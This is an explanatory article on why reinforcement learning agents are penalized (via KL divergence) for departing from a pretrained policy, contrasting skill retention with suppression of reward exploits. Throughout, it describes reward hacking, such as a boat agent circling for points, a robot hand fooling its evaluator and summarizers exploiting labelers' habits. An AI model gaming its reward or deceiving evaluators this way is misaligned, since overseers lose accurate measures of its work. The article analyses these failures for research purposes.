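# Skill Retention and Exploit Suppression: Why Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Penalized for Leaving a Pretrained Policy

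## The penalty and the reasons given for it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Researchers often start with an agent that has already learned to imitate people, and many add a penalty that grows as the agent departs from that imitation. The penalty is used in training Minecraft agents and chatbots, among other systems. Some researchers use it to preserve skills the agent would otherwise lose, while others use it to stop the agent from exploiting a reward that only roughly measures what they want.

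### From imitation to reward

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. It is usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into a probability for each available action. For a Minecraft agent, the actions are key presses and mouse movements. A language model is also a policy, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

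Behavior cloning trains a policy network on a record of what people saw and did, so that it assigns high probability to the actions they took. Training minimizes the sum of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) over the recorded moments, where π is the policy, a_t is the action at moment t, and o_1 to o_t are the observations up to then. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, built a Minecraft policy this way from about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video. The videos don't record key presses, so the team first trained a separate network on a much smaller set of sessions with logged inputs, then used it to fill in the missing actions.

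A cloned policy reproduces its demonstrators' habits, including the poor ones, and nothing in its training pushes it to do better than they did. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adds that pressure by training the cloned policy (from here on, the pretrained policy) further on reward. Starting from a pretrained policy helps a great deal when rewards are hard to reach. Baker and colleagues point out that collecting one log from a tree directly in front of the player takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and they put a naive random policy's chance of doing this at one in 2^60. A policy trained on demonstrations of people chopping wood is much more likely to succeed.

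To penalize departure from the pretrained policy, one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over actions drawn from p, of the log ratio of each action's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero when the distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally gives a different value, so "the KL penalty" can refer to more than one penalty.

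Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalty into the reward itself:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the original reward, ρ is the pretrained policy and π is the policy in training. The average of the logarithm over responses produced by π equals KL(π || ρ). The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence is penalized relative to reward. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very large β keeps π very close to ρ. Baker and colleagues instead added the divergence as a separate loss beside the reinforcement learning objective, but they also measured it against a frozen copy of the pretrained policy.

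### What can go wrong without it

Neural networks keep many abilities in the same set of weights. Training on new data to improve one ability can therefore overwrite another that the data never exercises, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even if the reward perfectly describes what the designer wants, because the reward does nothing to protect a skill that the agent has not yet needed.

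Collapse is a loss of variety in an agent's responses. If one response scores slightly higher than the others, an agent that only maximizes reward gains no reward by continuing to produce the others, so its probabilities drift toward that one response. This may be harmless if that response is the best one, but often it isn't, and an agent that has stopped trying alternatives will not discover a better one.

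The remaining problem is that designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they train agents on a stand-in, called the proxy reward, such as points, distance traveled, or a score from another model. The true reward measures what the designer wants and is not used in training. An exploit is behavior that raises the proxy reward without achieving what the designer wants.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but its average score was 20 percent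 higher than that of human players.

This kind of behavior goes by several names. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. Reward hacking is the more common term in work on language models. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define it formally by comparing a proxy reward with the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

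The boat's score, the number experimenters most often plot, went up even as the agent failed. Forgetting usually makes the score fall or stop rising, because the agent can no longer do something that would have earned it reward.

### Two rationales for one term

Baker and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to prevent forgetting, a reason that applies even if the reward is correct. A major problem with reinforcement learning fine-tuning, they write, is that "previously learned skills can be lost before their value is realized." For example, the pretrained policy may have had some latent ability to smelt iron, because it had trained on video of people using furnaces, but smelting becomes useful only after a long chain of other steps. While the agent practices the early steps, nothing in the reward maintains its ability to smelt. The penalty is meant to preserve such skills until the agent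 needs them. When the team removed it, progress stalled early, which they attributed to forgetting.

The other rationale developed around reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method that made language models into assistants. People compare two or more responses and pick the one they prefer. A reward model, itself a neural network, learns to predict their choices, and its scores then serve as the reward for training the language model. These scores are an imperfect proxy for what people want, because the comparisons may not capture it and the reward model only approximates the comparisons. The problem of the boat can therefore still occur when the reward is learned from people. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

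*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the second rationale when it explains that the developers added a KL penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model." Overoptimization means training so hard against the reward model that its score keeps rising after the quality people care about has stopped improving. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also warns that if training maximizes the learned reward alone, "the policy may exploit reward-model errors." She calls the KL term the trust region of RLHF, meaning the zone within which the reward is reliable. She lists as a limitation that KL regularization is a heuristic whose right strength depends on the problem.

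Ziegler and colleagues, who helped bring the penalty into RLHF, wrote that it "has several purposes." It rewards randomness and keeps the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. It was also part of the task itself in their style-writing experiments, where they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) listed two purposes. The KL term encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode." It also keeps the policy from producing summaries too unlike those the reward model was trained on.

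A little algebra shows how the same term can serve both ends. Expanding the logarithm, the quantity that training maximizes becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \rho],$$

where H(π) is the entropy of the current policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The entropy part works against collapse. The last part makes a response expensive when the pretrained policy would hardly ever have produced it, and this is what ties the agent to familiar ground. Whether the reward model is reliable on that ground is a separate matter. For InstructGPT there was some reason to expect it, because most of the human comparisons behind the reward model concerned responses from the supervised policies that served as the reference. Outside that range a reward model's scores are extrapolations, some too low and some too high, and training moves the policy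 toward the ones that are too high.

The penalty in the Minecraft work has a somewhat different purpose from either of these. Deterring collapse comes close, since a collapsed policy has also lost things it could once do. But Stiennon and colleagues used another method to protect the pretrained policy from damage. They gave the value function, a network that predicts future reward during training, its own parameters, because otherwise its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early on. The InstructGPT objective separates limiting overoptimization from preserving abilities even more plainly. The KL penalty is there to limit overoptimization, but reinforcement learning with the penalty still made the models worse on public language benchmarks. To restore the lost abilities, the developers added a second term, with its own coefficient, for further training on the original pretraining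 text.

Some sources do not clearly separate suppressing exploits from preventing forgetting. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents regularization as a way to prevent overoptimization, in which a model learns too much from a given reward and its performance drops outside the training distribution. An exploit or forgetting could equally cause such a drop. *SuperHF* (2023) goes further and counts collapse as a symptom of reward hacking. It compared training with and without the penalty and found that the model trained without it gave very similar answers to everything while earning the highest rewards. Calling this reward hacking is defensible if the designers wanted variety. But the experiment measured collapse by the similarity between answers, and a model that repeats "a single good strategy", as the paper puts it, may be worse for its users only in its lack of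 variety.

There was also early doubt that mixing imitation with reward could serve as a safeguard. Clark and Amodei had proposed learning from demonstrations as one remedy for the boat, on the reasonable assumption that most people try to finish the race. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, objected that published algorithms that add an imitation term to a reinforcement learning objective "are not designed to deal with errors in the reward function." He argued that such weighted sums can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong. He was not discussing KL-penalized language models, so his objection does not automatically apply to them, but it gives reason to doubt that an agent is safe whenever it stays somewhat close to human behavior.

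### What a falling score can show

If an agent trained without the penalty gets less reward than one trained with it, that is good evidence that the penalty helps the agent learn. If the shortfall is in tasks that depend on pretrained skills, it is also evidence that the penalty helps the agent retain those skills, though a loss of variety could produce a similar curve. The result is not evidence that the penalty prevents exploits, because an exploit raises the proxy reward, and here the unpenalized agent's proxy reward was lower. That agent might have settled on a trick that yields less reward than the intended route, but the score alone would not distinguish this from forgetting how to continue.

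If the score rises when the penalty is removed, the agent may have begun to exploit flaws in the reward, or it may have become better at the task because it no longer had to stay close to its mediocre teachers. Only a separate measurement of the true reward can show which happened. In her chapter on RLHF, Bista advises never evaluating a system only with the reward model used to train it.

Even human evaluation may not be independent of the reward. The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained with the penalty mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, yet their labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that the labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy and that the models were exploiting this habit. They warned that when the same people supply the reward and evaluate the model, good results show only that training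 fitted those people's judgments.

When researchers use a second measure, the penalty can look less effective than its reputation suggests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every penalty strength tried. The researchers scored this with a judge model they treated as the gold standard, not with the judge that supplied the reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the penalty as "not a free defense" because it helps only where the original model behaves better than it would after training without the penalty.

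If the penalty is meant to retain skills, β can in principle be lowered once the agent has practiced those skills, because the reward then maintains them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a penalty meant to suppress exploits, because the flaw in the reward is still there at the end of training. Someone who reads a retention result as a safety result may relax the penalty while it is still needed, or trust it where it never suppressed exploits. It therefore matters which of the two effects the experiments show, and how many of them measured exploitation at all.

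## How the form of the penalty decides what it protects

Two teams that both report a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy may have trained with quite different terms. They may have ordered the two policies differently in the divergence. One team may have added the divergence to the training loss while the other subtracted it from the reward. One may also have measured it in states the current agent visits, and the other in states saved from pretraining. Each choice affects whether the penalty mainly protects old skills or mainly deters new behavior.

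### The direction of the divergence

Forward KL, KL(pretrained || current), averages the log ratio over the actions the pretrained policy would take, so it becomes large when the current policy has nearly stopped taking one of them. Reverse KL, KL(current || pretrained), averages over the actions the current policy takes, so it becomes large when the agent often does something the pretrained policy would almost never do.

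Baker and colleagues write their Minecraft penalty with the pretrained policy first, which makes it forward KL. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) also uses forward KL to define kickstarting, which keeps a student policy close to an already trained one in the states the student visits. Lambert describes reverse KL as the most common penalty for language models trained against a reward model. He adds that forward KL is closer to behavioral cloning. This is because minimizing forward KL means raising the log-probability of the pretrained policy's actions, as if that policy were the demonstrator.

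Suppose that in some state of a game the pretrained policy takes an ordinary action with probability 0.90, uses a rare skill with probability 0.09 and triggers an exploit with probability 0.01. Policy A has almost forgotten the skill. Policy B triggers the exploit half the time and has scaled down the other two actions in proportion. With natural logarithms, the divergences are:

| Policy | Ordinary | Rare skill | Exploit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
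|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| A (forgets the skill) | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| B (adopts the exploit) | 0.4545 | 0.0455 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The lost skill adds 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.001), or about 0.40, to A's forward KL. The ordinary action, which A takes more often than the pretrained policy does, offsets about 0.08 of that. Losing the skill contributes almost nothing to reverse KL, which multiplies the skill's log ratio by 0.001, its probability under A. For B, the exploit contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.96, to reverse KL. It contributes slightly less than zero to forward KL, which is positive for B only because the exploit has halved the probability of every other action.

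Both directions of KL penalize the exploit (B) more than the forgotten skill (A), partly because B moves much more probability. The forward KL penalty is about twice as large for B as for A, while the reverse KL penalty is about 18 times as large. Relative to exploitation, forward KL therefore penalizes forgetting about nine times as heavily as reverse KL does.

More extreme cases widen the gap. If A's probability of using the skill drops to one in a million, its forward KL rises to 0.94 and its reverse KL barely moves. If instead the pretrained policy's probability of triggering the exploit is one in a million, B's reverse KL rises to about 6.2, while its forward KL rises only from 0.64 to 0.69.

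It also helps to ask how much reward it takes to produce each kind of change. With a reverse-KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a single decision is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where ρ is the pretrained policy, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing reverse KL to this target. Policy B is exactly this optimum when the exploit earns about 4.6β more than the other actions. A shortfall of about 4.6β is also what it takes to drive the rare skill down to one in a thousand.

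Under forward KL the best policy is instead

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\beta\,\rho(a)}{\lambda - r(a)},$$

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Now the exploit needs an advantage of only about 2β to reach one half, but the skill must earn about 89β less than the other actions before its probability falls to one in a thousand. The reason is that an action's probability shrinks exponentially with its reward shortfall under reverse KL, and only in inverse proportion to it under forward KL. A forward-KL penalty strong enough to preserve a skill may therefore be much too weak to stop an exploit. These figures assume one isolated decision and training that reaches the optimum, which a neural network learning many skills at once may not do.

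Reverse KL heavily penalizes behavior that is unlikely under the pretrained policy, so the penalty is only as sensible as that policy's probabilities. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested what happens when a cloned policy is overconfident. The experiment fixed the policy's average actions at a level that earned 60 percent of the best possible performance, then progressively reduced its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell. For normally distributed actions, reverse KL includes the squared distance between the two policies' average actions divided by twice the pretrained policy's variance, so when that variance is tiny, even a small and useful correction receives an extremely large penalty.

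### In the loss or in the reward

Baker and colleagues added the divergence to the loss at each state the agent visits, whereas Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward. The difference matters whenever an action leads to states where the agent will later diverge from the pretrained policy.

An agent reaches a fork where the pretrained policy turns left and right equally often. On the left, the agent behaves just as the pretrained policy would. On the right is a room where it has learned to act differently, with a divergence of 2 at each of ten steps. A penalty in the loss pulls its behavior in the room back toward the pretrained policy but gives it no reason to turn left. If the penalty is in the reward, the agent can reduce it either by following the pretrained policy in the room or by staying out of the room. Turning right subtracts 20β from its future reward, so the agent will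 do so only if the room offers more than that in extra reward.

The form of the penalty matters for exploits that take several steps to set up. A penalty in the reward can discourage the first, innocent-looking step, while a penalty in the loss discourages only actions that are themselves unusual. For the same reason, a reward penalty could make an agent avoid unfamiliar places where it would have found something useful.

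Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, analyzed this distinction for students that learn from a teacher policy. In their account, the loss aligns the student with the teacher at the current step, and the reward term aligns it over the long run. They also proved that when the states come from the student's own behavior, the usual loss-only update is not the gradient of any function. It still converges to the teacher in simple cases, where each state has separate action probabilities and there is no other reward. Convergence can fail once the environment's reward is added. In their counterexample, the teacher distinguishes two states that the student cannot, and the student's policy oscillates forever.

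To fix this, they keep the loss and add a reward equal to minus the divergence at the next state, which makes the agent account for where its actions lead. They acknowledge that practitioners often hide the problem by lowering the learning rate or stopping early, so the proof doesn't mean kickstarting will fail in practice.

Computing the exact divergence over all of a language model's possible responses is infeasible, so developers estimate it from the tokens the model produced. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common estimates. K1 is log(π/ρ) for the sampled token, and K3 is w − 1 − log w, where w = ρ/π. Both average to reverse KL.

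The trouble comes when software treats these estimates as losses and differentiates them. The gradient of K1 then averages to zero, so there is effectively no penalty at all. K3 gives

$$(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi,$$

and averaging this over tokens drawn from π leaves −Σρ∇log π, which is the gradient of forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives this result, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) had reached the same gradient with the names of the two directions swapped. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models to reason, uses K3 in the loss. A GRPO training log can therefore report an estimate of reverse KL while the penalty pulls on the model, token by token, as forward KL would. Going by the three-action example, that makes it better at retaining skills and weaker against exploits than its name suggests.

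Shah and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. K1 in the reward, the only arrangement with the correct gradient for whole responses, trained stably and produced models that did better on both mathematics and college science questions. K1 in the loss was unstable at several penalty strengths, and training collapsed with K3 in the reward. K3 in the loss was stable despite its bias. The reward came from checking answers against a known solution, so the experiments did not test whether any arrangement is better at suppressing exploits.

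### Which states the penalty covers

Kickstarting and replay cloning use the same forward KL but average it over different states. In the notation used above,

$$L_{\text{kickstart}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho(s)\,\|\,\pi(s))\big], \qquad L_{\text{replay}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\rho(s)\,\|\,\pi(s))\big],$$

where B is a store of states from pretraining.

Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can already pick up and place an object. Its new task puts the object behind a closed drawer, which it hasn't learned to open. While it practices on the drawer, it doesn't reach the states where it would handle the object. Those states have zero weight in the kickstarting loss, so the loss contributes no gradient to preserve the object-handling behavior. Every update for the drawer also changes network weights that both abilities share, so the arm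 can forget how to handle the object. Replay cloning continues to train the network on stored object-handling states, whether or not the robot reaches them.

Kickstarting also trains the robot to imitate the pretrained policy in front of the drawer, where that policy has no useful behavior. Wołczyk and colleagues say this is why kickstarting failed in such tasks, although it beat replay cloning in the dungeon game NetHack.

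A penalty on visited states may still protect skills the agent doesn't use in those states, by limiting how much the shared weights change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer some support for this in *RL's Razor*. They found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier abilities the model forgets. But they compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and did not show that adding a penalty on the new task would protect any particular old skill.

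Sampling from the current agent has advantages too. Czarnecki and colleagues trained students in 1,000 random grid worlds, varying whether the teacher, the student or a uniformly random policy chose the path. When the student chose, it matched the teacher more closely in the states the student itself visited. They point out that a nearly deterministic teacher visits only a small part of its world, so a student trained only on the teacher's paths never learns what the teacher would do elsewhere.

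The choice of states on which the penalty is computed matters for exploits, which often occur in states that demonstrators never reached. A penalty computed only on stored states doesn't directly constrain the agent there. A penalty computed on the agent's own states does, but it relies on the pretrained policy's action probabilities, which may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. Both penalties compare actions within a state, while a penalty on the occupancy measure (how often the agent visits each state) can also discourage the agent from spending time in unusual states.

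### What both directions do to training

For small changes the direction hardly matters. When π is close to ρ, forward and reverse KL are both approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\rho(a))^2}{\rho(a)},$$

and differ appreciably only after the policy has moved some distance. Either can therefore act as a brake on early updates. Baker and colleagues suspect that this happened in Minecraft. When they removed the penalty, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs at the standard learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They had to reduce the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best of five they tried. Their explanation is that the penalty had prevented overly large steps, especially early on, before the value function had learned to predict reward. An ablation of the penalty thus removes a brake as well as a protection against forgetting.

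Both directions also preserve randomness. In the formulas above, the best policy gives a positive probability to every action that the pretrained policy might take. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for reverse KL when the pretrained policy gives every action some probability. The guarantee is weak in practice, because a positive probability can still be too small for the action ever to occur during training.

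Baker and colleagues used the penalty in place of the usual entropy bonus. They wanted the agent to fall back on humanlike behavior whenever all its actions seemed equally good, because that behavior was more likely than random key presses to lead somewhere new.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), KL regularization "merely opposes" the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the objective itself favors a spread of outcomes. The KL penalty would then serve only to keep the policy near its reference.

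### Comparisons of forward and reverse KL in language models

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL contributes to both forgetting and loss of variety. Before training, they sampled eight answers per problem from the original model and set aside the problems it had mastered, which for the Llama model meant at least six correct answers. They applied forward KL only to these problems, using stored answers from the original model. They left the remaining problems unpenalized so that the model could explore freely.

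Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The mathematics column averages similar multiple-attempt scores over six sets of problems.

| Model | Bird, one attempt | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
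|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL, mastered problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

The two penalties performed almost identically on Bird itself, but forward KL retained more of the Spider score and all of the mathematics score, while reverse KL did worse on mathematics than no penalty. Training the same Llama model on mathematics instead lowered its average multiple-attempt score from 55.06 to 54.44 with forward KL and to 49.64 with reverse KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under both penalties, from 65.39 to 70.39 with forward KL and to 68.01 with reverse KL.

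The forward-KL method also selects the problems it applies to and supplies stored, mostly correct answers to them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Li and colleagues' tests of α-divergences, a family that lies between reverse and forward KL, help separate these effects. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.8, toward forward KL, increased Pass@16 on Spider from 80.1 to 83.6, which suggests that direction matters. But even at 0.2 the mathematics score was 57.90, well above the 48.45 of ordinary reverse KL, so much of the benefit on mathematics may come from rehearsing mastered problems. The choice of problems clearly mattered in another test, which used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Applying it to every problem raised Pass@16 on Spider to 90.3 but lowered single-attempt accuracy on Bird to 57.4, below GRPO's.

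Reverse KL can also reduce forgetting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried three strengths of a reverse-KL penalty in the reward and found that stronger penalties partly preserved earlier abilities. Model averaging, which blends the weights from before and after training, gave a much better trade-off.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares forward and reverse KL in a simulation with one old and one new peak of probability. Forward KL led to less forgetting when the policy could represent only a single peak, and reverse KL led to less when it could represent several. The divergence measured distance to the new task's target, so minimizing it meant learning the new task. The results therefore provide little evidence about which direction works better for holding a model near its pretrained policy.

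*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL as penalties toward a reference model, and reverse KL gave better results on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The researchers suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers too random. This fits Li and colleagues' results, since variety helps when a model has many attempts but can hurt when it has only one. Both teams rewarded answers that a program could check and measured how many problems the models solved, so neither comparison tests the prediction that reverse KL suppresses exploits better.

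## How fine-tuning erases skills and how a penalty keeps them

Baker and colleagues added their penalty because an agent can lose a skill, such as smelting iron, before it has a chance to use that skill. Wołczyk and colleagues explain how this happens and test their explanation in a dungeon game, a platform game and a simulated robot task.

### Forgetting a skill before it is needed

They divide the states of a task into two sets. CLOSE states lie near the start, so the agent visits them constantly from the beginning of fine-tuning. The agent reaches FAR states only once it has learned to get through the CLOSE states. In a video game, CLOSE might be the first level and FAR all the later ones.

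Suppose an agent already behaves well in FAR when fine-tuning begins. Every episode starts in CLOSE, so nearly all its early data comes from there. Updates that improve its behavior in CLOSE also change the weights it uses in FAR, and while it isn't visiting FAR, it gets no reward there to correct the damage. By the time it gets through CLOSE, it performs badly in FAR and has to relearn it. Ordinary supervised training mostly avoids this because it keeps sampling examples from every part of the task in random order.

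Wołczyk and colleagues describe two ways an agent can get into this position. In a *state coverage gap*, the agent learned FAR in pretraining but never learned CLOSE. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do the whole task. Its small errors compound, so it rarely gets past CLOSE, even though it would do reasonably well in FAR. The second gap can affect any agent cloned from a fixed set of recordings. Wołczyk and colleagues cite the Minecraft work as an example of such pretraining.

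Their smallest example has two states and one adjustable number, θ. In state s₀ the agent moves to s₁ with probability θ. In s₁ it stays with probability f, which also depends on θ, much as two skills in a network depend on shared weights. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving to s₁ and 1 for each step it stays there. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so an agent that goes straight to s₁ and stays there collects the maximum total of 10.

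For the state coverage gap, staying in s₀ earns nothing, falling back from s₁ costs 1, and f = |2θ − 1|. The total expected reward from s₀ is then

$$v_0(\theta) = 10\cdot\frac{\theta - 0.9\,\theta\,(1-f)}{1 - 0.9f + 0.9\,\theta}.$$

Pretraining took place only in s₁ and left θ at 0, where the agent never leaves s₁. But it also never leaves s₀, where it now starts. Fine-tuning raises θ, so the agent enters s₁ more often but stays there less reliably. The value climbs to 2.22 at θ = 0.11, drops to about 0.34 at θ = 0.5, then rises to 10 at θ = 1, so an agent that follows the gradient gets stuck at 2.22. It gets stuck because raising θ damages its behavior in s₁. If f had stayed at 1, the value would be 10θ/(0.1 + 0.9θ), which rises all the way to 10. With only one parameter, the agent can't learn to leave s₀ without that damage. A large network usually has other ways to learn the new behavior,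 and a penalty can push it toward one of them.

For the imperfect cloning gap, staying in s₀ earns 0.99 and falling back earns nothing. Here f declines slowly from 1 to 0.95 as θ goes from 0 to 0.975, then returns to 1 at θ = 1, which is the best setting. A copying error of 0.05 puts the agent at θ = 0.95, on the wrong side of the dip, and the gradient carries it down to θ = 0.08, where the value is 9.93. (The paper's running text swaps the two formulas for f, but the assignment in its figure captions, used here, reproduces the printed values.) This example is less dramatic than the first, because the agent loses less than 1 percent of the reward. The main change is that the agent has stopped going to s₁, though once there it still stays more than 99 percent of the time.

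A slightly larger example shows interference between shared weights. An agent has to walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then walk left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and it moves right with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation, w and b are its only weights, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Pretraining covers only the walk home. If the agent learned to go left through a negative w, it already walks right on the way out, because the observation has the opposite sign. If it learned through a negative b, it walks left in both phases, and learning to fetch the apple then pushes b up and ruins the walk home. The agent tends to rely on b when c is small, and forgetting was worse in that case. Forgetting was also worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent took longer to reach the phase it already knew.

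### NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates a new map for every run, so a player has to learn general habits instead of memorizing levels. The pretrained policy was trained to imitate AutoAscend, the strongest NetHack bot, which is rule-based, using 115 billion of its moves. This clone scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level, so this is an imperfect cloning gap in which the first level is CLOSE.

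Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned this policy alone and with each of three retention methods. Kickstarting and replay cloning are the two forms of forward KL described earlier. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, penalizes changes to the network's weights and does not refer to actions at all. They then played 1,000 games with the final version of each agent:

| Training | Score | Dungeon level | Gold |
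|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 647 | 1.02 | 9 |
| With EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 | 217 |
| With replay cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 | 582 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 857 |

Fine-tuning alone cut the agent's score to about an eighth of where it started, slightly below that of an agent that had never seen a demonstration. With kickstarting, the agent doubled its starting score. Retention may not account for the whole gap between the plain agent and the three that used a retention method, because only the plain agent trained with the usual bonus for random actions.

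The NetHack score is also a proxy. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that expert human players can finish the game with a low score. They checked other measures of progress, such as gold and depth, and these mostly rose along with the score, so kickstarting doesn't appear to have raised the score at the expense of real progress. There is also no sign that the penalty stopped an exploit, since the agent without it did worse than the retention agents on almost everything.

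In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very sparse rewards, the researchers pretrained an agent only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room, which created a state coverage gap. Replay cloning, using more than 500 recorded playthroughs by the pretrained agent, sped up learning and raised the final return. Its advantage over plain fine-tuning appeared at around 20 million steps, when the agents began to enter Room 7. EWC also sped up learning, but leveled off at a lower return than replay cloning.

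The robot had to complete four subtasks in a single episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The researchers pretrained it on the last two until it always succeeded. After fine-tuning with replay cloning, the robot completed all four subtasks 80 percent of the time. EWC did less well, and plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch.

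Each subtask in this experiment ends when the robot succeeds, so the robot could have exploited the reward by delaying success to keep collecting it. To discourage this, the researchers gave the robot, on success, 1.5 times the reward it would have earned in the remaining time. The retention penalty played no part in this fix, and the 80 percent figure measures completed tasks, not reward.

### Direct evidence of forgetting

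A poor final score could have causes other than forgetting, so Wołczyk and colleagues also tested FAR skills directly during training. In NetHack, they saved 200 AutoAscend games, each when the bot first entered level 4. At regular intervals, they had the agent in training continue from these saves and recorded how many points it added. They did the same for the Sokoban level, a side branch of the dungeon where the player has to push boulders into pits.

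On level 4, EWC did better than plain fine-tuning for a while, and kickstarting and replay cloning did better throughout. This is good evidence that plain fine-tuning damaged a skill the agent started with, because the test doesn't depend on whether the agent could reach level 4 by itself.

Plain fine-tuning lost the Sokoban skill, but some of that loss may have been an intended effect of the reward rather than accidental damage. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward, and the agent turned to strategies that brought rewards sooner. The loss was still harmful, because completing Sokoban unlocks equipment that matters later. The researchers say that future work needs to distinguish behaviors an agent should keep from those it should forget. A KL penalty can't do this by itself, since it resists any move away from the pretrained policy, whether the move abandons a useful skill or a bad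 habit.

One experiment in Montezuma's Revenge started the agent in Room 7 and measured how often it succeeded there. Under plain fine-tuning, the success rate fell considerably. It began to recover once the agent reached the room in normal play, but never returned to the pretrained level. With replay cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed near that level throughout. When pretraining began at Room 14, however, it dropped even with replay cloning.

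Within 100,000 steps, the robot had forgotten how to push the object around the wall, even though it still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. Losing a few correct actions is enough to fail a task that needs a long run of them. When the robot eventually relearned the subtask, it assigned lower probabilities to the original actions than before, which suggests that it had found a new solution rather than recovered the old one.

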